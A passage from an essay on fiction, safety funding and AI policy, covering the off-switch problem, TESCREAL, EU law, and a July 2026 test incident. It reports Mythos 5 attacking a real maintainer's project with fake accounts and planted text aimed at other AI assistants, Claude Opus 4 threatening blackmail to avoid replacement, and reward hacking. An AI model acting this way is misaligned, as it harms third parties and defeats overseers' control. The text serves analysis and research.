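The governments that blocked a mandate could have found the film plausible. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient and that the talks had to take account of states' defence interests. A government terrified by the drones might still want to have them before its rivals did. Kritski and Almeida's argument that fear creates pressure for negotiation fits the 98 states better than the few whose consent matters most.

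### Speeding up a decision and changing it

A film can speed up a decision officials would have made anyway, or it can lead them to do something they would otherwise have rejected or never considered. *WarGames* probably sped up NSDD-145. Before Reagan saw the film, experts had already diagnosed the problem and an agency was ready to do the work, but they lacked a president's attention.

Speed can affect the contents of a policy too. When a leader suddenly wants an answer, the people who already have one get to write the policy. In 1983, those people were Latham and the NSA. If Congress had first debated computer security publicly and at length, Brooks could have raised his objections before the NSA received its new powers, and Congress might not have needed to take some of those powers away three years later.

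A film's influence on policy also depends on how many people have to agree to the policy. Reagan and Biden could each sign an order on their own authority, so a film needed to impress only the president. For the same reason, Trump could cancel Biden's order on his own. A hacking law needed majorities in both houses of Congress, and a mandate in Geneva needed the consent of every participating government.

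Even *WarGames* did not persuade Reagan's officials to act on its main warning, that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons. When the film's writers, Lasker and Parkes, visited NORAD, its commander, General James Hartinger, told them he loved this message. He complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the process to save time. Reagan's directive NSDD-145 dealt with eavesdropping and break-ins and did not limit automation in nuclear command.

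## How AI safety became a funded field of research

The first money for AI safety research came from private donors, many of whom had learned about superintelligence from essays, books and conference talks. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to build a superintelligence soon, because they expected it to free people from disease, poverty and death. Geraci's thesis that writing about AI follows a religious pattern of salvation fits these early years well.

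Yudkowsky later wrote that he had once assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and act on it. He gave up this assumption in the early 2000s, and the institute turned to preventing a harmful superintelligence. It still expected a single machine to decide humanity's future soon, but no longer expected the outcome to be good by default.

The institute stayed small, but it had wealthy supporters. In 2006 it started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Thiel met the founders of DeepMind, a London company that intended to build AGI, through the summit and became one of the company's first investors. In 2013, after selling the summit to Singularity University, the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

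Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a jab at a critic, but Altman co-founded OpenAI and was in a position to know. His account suggests that warnings about superintelligence helped to create the companies now trying to build it.

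### Bostrom's book and the first large grants

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. The book rests on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and still have making paperclips as its only goal. The second is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Bostrom added that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could correct it. If he is right, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could destroy humanity without malice.

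In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico where the Future of Life Institute brought academic and industrial AI researchers together with Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who feared superintelligence. The conference's open letter called in restrained terms for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Days later Musk promised the institute $10 million for such research. Almost 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a research centre led by Bostrom, but others paid for work on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of automation.

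Musk's own words link the book to the money, and the two came only five months apart. But in June 2014, before the book came out, he said he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI. Neural networks had also improved rapidly since 2012, and Google had just bought DeepMind. The book probably made an existing worry clearer and identified people to fund.

Open Philanthropy, backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became a much more important funder than Musk. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, was sceptical at first. In 2012, while working for the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long explanation of why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the risk, and Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. It still had reservations about MIRI's research and gave it only $500,000 that year, compared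 with $5.6 million for a new centre under Stuart Russell at Berkeley. In 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI, which was developing AGI. Open Philanthropy supported the ideas in Bostrom's book, but most of its money went to mainstream computer science and OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. The table compares the organisation's recent totals, from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, with some earlier grants and the largest philanthropic programmes concerned with AI's effects on society.

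| Year | Funder | Purpose | Sum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk and Open Philanthropy | First AI safety grants of the Future of Life Institute | 7 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 30 over three years |
| 2017 | Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and others | Ethics and governance of AI | 27 |
| 2021 | Ford, MacArthur and other foundations | Founding of the Distributed AI Research Institute | 3.7 |
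| 2023 | Ten foundations | AI in the public interest, including present harms | More than 200 |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and building the field | 168 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | The same | 351 |
| 2025 | Ten foundations ("Humanity AI") | AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture | 500 over five years |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and building the field | More than 1,000 expected |

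In 2017 the two kinds of philanthropy were about the same size. By 2026 one safety funder, Coefficient Giving, expected to commit about ten times as much per year as the Humanity AI foundations had promised. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving has also started to fund work closer to present harms. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10–30 million for research and policy on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

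These sums exaggerate the difference somewhat. Philanthropy addressing AI's present harms has no dominant funder and no published total, and universities, regulators and civil rights groups pay for much of the work from their general budgets. Some safety grants also help with present problems, since methods for detecting deceptive models may also detect fraudulent ones.

Coefficient Giving attributes its growth to recent rapid progress in AI, software agents that write code, AI companies' revenue, and its head of AI grantmaking's experience of using AI every day. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. None of these reasons depends on an image of the end of the world. But rapid progress also makes fraud and job loss more urgent, so it cannot explain why the extra money went mainly to safety. The funder had decided years earlier to look for risks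 on the scale of a global catastrophe, and that decision owes a good deal to Bostrom and people who thought like him.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

MIRI's early technical agenda and Bostrom's book mostly concerned one very capable agent with a fixed goal. A standard problem was why such an agent would resist being switched off. Suppose a warehouse robot has the single goal of sorting as many parcels as possible today. It will sort 1,000 if it runs all day. There is a 10 per cent chance that a supervisor will switch it off before it starts. The robot could first jam the switch, which would take as long as sorting five parcels. Its expected totals are:

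leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 parcels

jam the switch: 1,000 − 5 = 995 parcels

The robot jams its off switch because it could achieve almost no goal while turned off. It doesn't have to fear death or dislike its supervisor, and it would do the same whether it were making paperclips or looking for a cure for cancer. But it must understand what the switch does and how to jam it, which is why the problem seemed remote when robots could barely open doors.

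An obvious remedy is to credit the robot with 1,000 parcels if someone switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1,000, which is more than 995. But the robot now has no reason to repair a broken switch. If the designers set the credit slightly too high, at 1,100, the robot does best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by frightening the supervisor. Yudkowsky and three colleagues examined remedies of this kind in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, and found none satisfactory.

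Russell's group at Berkeley suggested in 2016 that a robot should be uncertain about what people want. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the robot's supervisor and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 worth of harm. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits and lets the supervisor stop any harmful action, the expected value is 6 − 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. That reason weakens as the robot becomes surer of its own judgement, and it disappears if the supervisor often makes mistakes.

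The mathematics of the all-powerful agent came from the definition of a rational agent as one that maximises expected value, which economists and AI textbooks had long used. Researchers who started from that definition would have reached the off-switch problem without any myth, including that of a vengeful god. The image of a single supreme machine probably had more influence on what the early agendas left out, such as competing companies, users who want different things, and large numbers of AI systems acting at once.

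*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, used a cleaning robot as its main example instead of a superintelligent machine. The robot might knock over a vase to save time, cover a mess so that it no longer sees one, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. It also has to learn from people who cannot check everything it does, and to cope when it moves from a factory to an office. The paper argued that researchers could study such accidents without extreme scenarios, which tended to make discussion speculative. Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which was therefore supporting people with very different ideas of the danger.

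In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) returned to the risk of extinction but did not focus on a single AI agent. It sorts research problems by how many people and how many AI systems they involve. Critch and Krueger thought that aligning one machine with one person was not enough, because every system might obey its owner while the systems' combined effects made the world unliveable. Similarly, drivers who all obey the traffic laws can still fill a city with smog. Fear of extinction had led to at least two research programmes, one about controlling a machine and one about coordinating many people and machines.

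### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think this history has a darker origin. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four hope, in different ways, that people will overcome their biological limits through technology. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists believe that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

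DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the beliefs behind much AGI research to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. The connection is real, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres add that discriminatory attitudes survived along with the ideas. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996.

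The same people also appear in one movement after another. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later became a leading longtermist. Yudkowsky took part in the extropian mailing list, called himself a singularitarian and then founded the rationalist community. Thiel and other donors paid for several of these projects. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that these common origins explain why AI's boosters and its doomers resemble each other.

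According to Gebru and Torres, the movements also share a vision of utopia in which enormous numbers of enhanced or digital people live throughout space. They see AGI as the way to get there, but an AGI that goes wrong would destroy this future and kill the people now alive. They therefore regard AGI as the most important technology in the world, out of both hope and fear.

Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that this belief drew money and talent into building AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they also object to AGI as engineering, because nobody has defined what such a system is for. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what load it must carry, but a machine meant to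 do everything has no such specification.

Critics answer that it is a genetic fallacy to judge ideas by their ancestry. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses ancestry to dismiss the risk. But if Gebru and Torres are explaining why rich people came to fund AGI, they should examine the origins of those ideas.

Another reply is that the acronym groups opponents together. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, accelerationists want them to leave it unrestricted, and many effective altruists donate to buy malaria nets. DAIR quotes a partial answer from Torres, that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that "are more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future, but legislators are choosing between a halt and no limits at all, and a category that includes supporters of both cannot explain which one they choose.

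People outside these movements have reached similar conclusions. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue the purpose we gave them instead of the one we meant. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern neural networks, spent decades in ordinary academic research before signing the 2023 statement on extinction. Neither fits the membership claim, although by 2023 both could draw on concepts and research funded by donors from these movements.

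The claim about membership is the best-supported part of the argument, and the funding and Altman's testimony show that membership had effects. There is weaker evidence that eugenic beliefs, rather than the prospect of enormous profit or scientific fame, led companies to pursue AGI. The objection to building systems with undefined uses is good, and it does not depend on any connection to transhumanism.

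### The July 2026 test incident

Early safety researchers had to imagine dangerous machines because none existed. By 2026, researchers could study real failures. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could hack. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

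The worst case involved Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In one, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software the victim relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. It also posted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants into helping.

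In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. In a simulation, the researchers resumed the task from the model's summary of its earlier work, after adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

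Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training that rewards models for completing tasks caused it. They call their evidence for this cause indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

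They then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and two never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which may be why they behaved well.

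This behaviour partly resembles the warehouse robot's, because the maintainer stood between the model and its goal, as the supervisor's switch did for the robot, and the model treated a person as an obstacle. But the early theory described an agent that pursues one goal consistently. Mythos 5 gave one judgement when questioned and acted on another when working, and nothing in the account suggests it had an aim beyond finishing the exercise. The incident is good evidence that capable agents will break limits to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that a machine had plans of its own.

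The incident changed what AISI worked on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports extensive work on evaluation security, monitoring and sandboxing (confining a program so that it cannot affect anything outside). The institute gives the incident as its reason, so no story is needed to explain these priorities. But researchers still draw on theory when deciding which dangers to test for. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models for a failure that theorists had long predicted, in which an AI sabotages research meant to keep it safe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed cases. The serious failure came three months later, in a routine hacking test.

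Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, has moved in a similar direction. Some of its supporters hoped to explain a model's workings completely, so that a deceptive superintelligence could not hide its plans. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, explains why his team turned to problems it could test on today's models. The team was influenced partly by a study in which Anthropic's researchers looked inside a Claude model for signs that it recognised safety tests.

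### Stories about hostile AI in training data

Stories may also affect AI systems directly. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including science fiction and research papers about dangerous AI. Developers then train it further to be helpful and safe. If most of the pretraining text about AI describes systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, the model might behave that way when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, and if it happens, written warnings about dangerous AI have slightly increased the danger.

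In tests in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to expose engineers' secrets to avoid being replaced. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Another explanation, based on the off-switch argument, is that a model that reasons well about its goal might work out for itself that being replaced would prevent it from reaching that goal. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right just by watching the model, so they have to change the text it is trained on.

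In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained one version of Claude on invented documents that described Claude constantly reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. It trained another version on documents saying Claude never did this. According to the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the first version cheated more when a difficult task gave it an incentive to, but fairly simple further training removed most of the difference.

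*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) was the first controlled study to vary the material about AI in models' training data from the beginning of training. The researchers trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They trained the first on ordinary internet text. For the second, they filtered out most material about AI, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The researchers then tested each model on thousands of scenarios that required a choice between an acceptable and a misaligned action.

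The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing the material about AI from that text lowered the figure to 31 per cent. Extra documents about bad AIs raised it to 51 per cent, and extra documents about good AIs lowered it to 9 per cent.

The last result is the most impressive because it held up on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Good examples reduced misaligned choices on those questions from 40 to 6 per cent, while bad examples left the rate unchanged. Even the 51 per cent on the first set is about what a model would score by choosing at random between the two answers. Removing text about AI helped on both sets, but the filter removed news and technical writing as well as stories about hostile robots, so the result doesn't show that fiction caused the misaligned choices.

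Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Even the model trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a fault may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on clear examples of it.

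OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model in March 2026, and *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative results. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning but not in safety. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the first two behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Training on documents about AI misconduct may have made the models more familiar with the subject without making them more likely to misbehave.

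Anthropic's evidence for its claim about science fiction comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave the model little guidance on acting as an agent. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations "most likely" learned from science fiction. One observation supporting this is that Claude behaved worse in a test when the AI in the scenario had another name. They also found that documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

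This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. The researchers did not compare the model with one trained without hostile fiction. In the same study, advice to users about ethical dilemmas worked at least as well as stories, but that does not show that the model blackmailed people because it had read too little advice.

In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, none of which involved AI. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. After training on harmless stories only, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

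In further tests, the model copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones resembled the assistant it was trained to be. If this holds for ordinary pretraining, a chatbot may be more likely to copy HAL 9000, who is courteous and useful before he starts killing the crew, than the Terminator. Nobody has tested this, and training stories have much more effect when they are concentrated than when the same stories are scattered across the internet.

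The AI Futures Project has a stake in the dispute because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read disaster scenario. Tice and colleagues used a passage from the scenario to write a test question. The AI Futures Project argues that later training shapes a model's behaviour far more than pretraining does, and that one more story makes very little difference. It also argues that companies could filter their training data more easily than they could stop people from writing about AI. OpenAI's results support the claim about later training, while those of Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good examples works better than filtering. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what models had learned from good examples.

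## Robots and AI in European Union law, 2017 to 2026

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots and AI, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, whose first recital, or stated reason, lists Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, the Czech writer who introduced the word. Under a later recital, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being, apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), an article for technology lawyers, asks whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century inspired the legislators.

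The European Parliament passed its resolution on robotics by 451 votes to 138, according to the official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution was not binding, because the Parliament can only ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose EU laws.

### What Parliament cut from the draft

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, presented the *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* in May 2016. The draft contained one claim about apocalypse and one about salvation, and neither reached the final text.

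| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein, Pygmalion, the Golem, Čapek | Included | Unchanged |
| AI surpassing human intellect | Possible in "a few decades", perhaps endangering "the survival of the species" | Possible "in the long-term"; no danger mentioned |
| Benefits in the longer term | "Virtually unbounded prosperity" | Claim removed |
| Asimov's laws | For people to follow until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | For people to follow; self-awareness removed |
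| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations" | Responsibility for damage, "in the long run" |

The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a collection of changes that members proposed that October, records who objected. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete the reference to Frankenstein and the sentence about survival. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted to keep only the possibility that AI would surpass human intellect, which is almost what Parliament adopted. Delvaux herself withdrew the promise of prosperity and made the timescale vaguer, but she tried to keep the warning about survival. That warning was gone by the time the Legal Affairs Committee completed the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) in January 2017.

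The same three liberals proposed a recital on discrimination, due process and transparency in machine learning, and Parliament adopted it word for word. Legislators had therefore considered and dropped a warning about human survival, but added one about present harms. The reference to Frankenstein probably stayed because it described people's fantasies and did not commit anyone to any action.

### Electronic personality

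Much of the resolution dealt with who should pay when a robot causes harm. Suppose a hospital buys a robot that lifts patients and learns from experience, and a year later the robot drops a patient. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the patient had to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the robot had worked properly when it left the factory and the hospital had used it correctly, the patient might get nothing.

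Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies, mostly compulsory insurance and compensation funds, and compared them with car insurance. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The nearest comparison is a company, which can own money and be sued although it is not human. The injured patient could then claim against the robot, which would need its own money or insurance to pay.

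Before Parliament voted, its Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a study from Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, who rejected legal personality for robots. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) argued that a company can act in law only because people act for it. Making a robot a legal person would achieve nothing if people also acted for the robot, and without them a machine with no will of its own could not act in law at all. She argued that insurance would compensate victims better. She thought supporters of robot personality had "a fanciful vision of the robot, inspired by science-fiction novels and cinema". She also objected that Asimov had made his laws vague to produce better plots and had addressed them to robots, not to people.

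Yet Nevejans thought that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had revived old fears about AI "not without justification". She thought conscious robots might one day destroy humanity, and wanted strict regulation of any research that might produce them.

In 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter to the Commission (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed it. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes their complaint that the proposal rested on a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". Delvaux replied that Parliament had only asked for a study and had never meant to give robots human rights. According to *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots* (Hansens), she personally preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk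 responsible for it.

The resolution supports Delvaux's account, since it also said that for now a human, not a robot, must be responsible. But her draft had gone further, mentioning robots' rights and proposing rules that would have let a robot's fund receive payment for the robot's services. The stories in the recitals made the accusation easy to believe, but the argument for electronic personality started from a real difficulty in compensating victims. The letter shows that its signatories thought fiction had influenced Parliament, but it does not prove that they were right.

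The Commission did not take up the idea. Its first response, in May 2017, focused on product liability, safety, insurance for autonomous cars and research funding, according to the National Law Review. An expert group it appointed in 2018 concluded that robots did not need legal personality because the harm they cause "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies", as CR-online's *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn., Dec 2019* (2019) reports. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment by legal scholars, called this a "radical exclusion" of the idea. Parliament also abandoned the idea in a resolution of October 2020.

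A new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, deals with the hospital's problem more directly. The injured patient still claims against a company, but the directive covers software, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective.

### The AI Act proposal of 2021

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 adapted the method the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices, in which a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements and attaches a CE mark before selling it. The proposal did not mention monsters or create a legal status for "electronic persons". How strict the rules were depended on how the AI was used. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed AI as high-risk when organisations used it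 to select job applicants, grade students, assess creditworthiness or assist the police, or when it was a safety component in certain products. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test them, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of chatbots would only have to make sure users were told they were talking to a machine, and developers of most other AI would have no new duties.

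The EU's powers help explain this design. Its treaties allow it to harmonise rules for goods sold across borders, so product safety law was the obvious model. The emphasis on fundamental rights also followed real cases. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

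In a 2023 study, the political scientist Onur Bakiner analysed 302 papers that companies, campaign groups and others submitted in response to the draft. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he found competing imaginaries about what AI is and how it relates to society, politics and law; whether law can or should guide technology; and how far legislators should intervene in scientific and technical disputes. Different kinds of organisation described their concerns differently and disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules.

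Interest groups in the same period differed in how they saw AI. Four robotics associations quoted by ANSA (2021) saw it mainly as a part of machines that existing safety law could already handle. They supported the aim of safe AI but expected severe damage to small businesses, and objected to compulsory certification by outside bodies. European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other civil society groups saw AI as a way to exercise power over people, and wanted more bans and a right to complain. The Future of Life Institute saw a general technology whose course depended on early decisions. Its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) to the Commission compared AI to the internet, which key policy choices had shaped. In its response to the 2021 draft, the institute complained that the Commission had overlooked systems with many purposes.

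Each view also suited the interests of those who held it, so the submissions are weak evidence that different imagined futures caused the disagreement. A robot manufacturer, for example, has reason to dislike certification fees whatever future it imagines.

### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

The draft law classified AI by its use, so it was hard to apply to models that people could use for almost anything. EU governments discussed how to treat such models in late 2021 and 2022, and in December 2022 they agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week before that agreement, so its success cannot explain why governments took up the subject, though it helps explain why the rules later became much stricter.

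In June 2023 Parliament voted to make developers of "foundation models" reduce risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy before release. Executives of large European companies protested in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* that the Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies lobbied against the rules.

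The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for openly released models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Engineers estimate the number with a simple formula:

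training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. Companies may argue that a model over the threshold is not dangerous, and the Commission may add models that fall below it.

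The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order of October 2023. In both cases, officials used the amount of computing as a proxy for abilities they could not yet measure reliably, and nothing known about AI suggests that danger begins at exactly 10^25 operations.

### Control, alignment and extinction in the record

Recital 110 of the Act lists possible systemic risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with making weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. The recital attributes much of this list to "international approaches". The phrase about control and alignment matches the declaration that governments signed at the British AI safety summit in November 2023. Most of the other items follow a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued two days before the summit, which repeated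 parts of the commitments American companies had made at the White House in July.

Negotiators copied the concern about losing control of AI into European law from agreements between governments, some of which drew on wording that AI companies had already accepted. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that critics of present harms informed the AI Act and that it focuses on those harms "rather than speculative future risks". Their description fits the 2021 proposal well but leaves out the rules on systemic risk.

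The Act does not mention human extinction. The worst outcome that recital 110 describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. In April 2023, members of Parliament working on the Act responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. That September, during negotiations on the Act, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the researchers' statement on extinction in her annual address to Parliament.

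Her speech shows that someone with real power over the outcome invoked extinction before negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk rules. But people who rejected talk of extinction also wanted to regulate general-purpose models. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, the AI Now Institute and dozens of other researchers and organisations urged the EU to cover these models in the AI Act because of discrimination, poor data and the concentration of power. Small businesses had a commercial reason to agree. If the Act covered only the final use, a ten-person company that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model would have to answer for faults it could not inspect. Fear of extinction may have affected which duties the Act attached to the largest models, but the Act would probably have covered general-purpose models anyway.

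### The Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, who in 2016 had tried to delete the sentence about the survival of the species, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The code goes far beyond the sentence she opposed, though it is not evidence that she had come to expect extinction.

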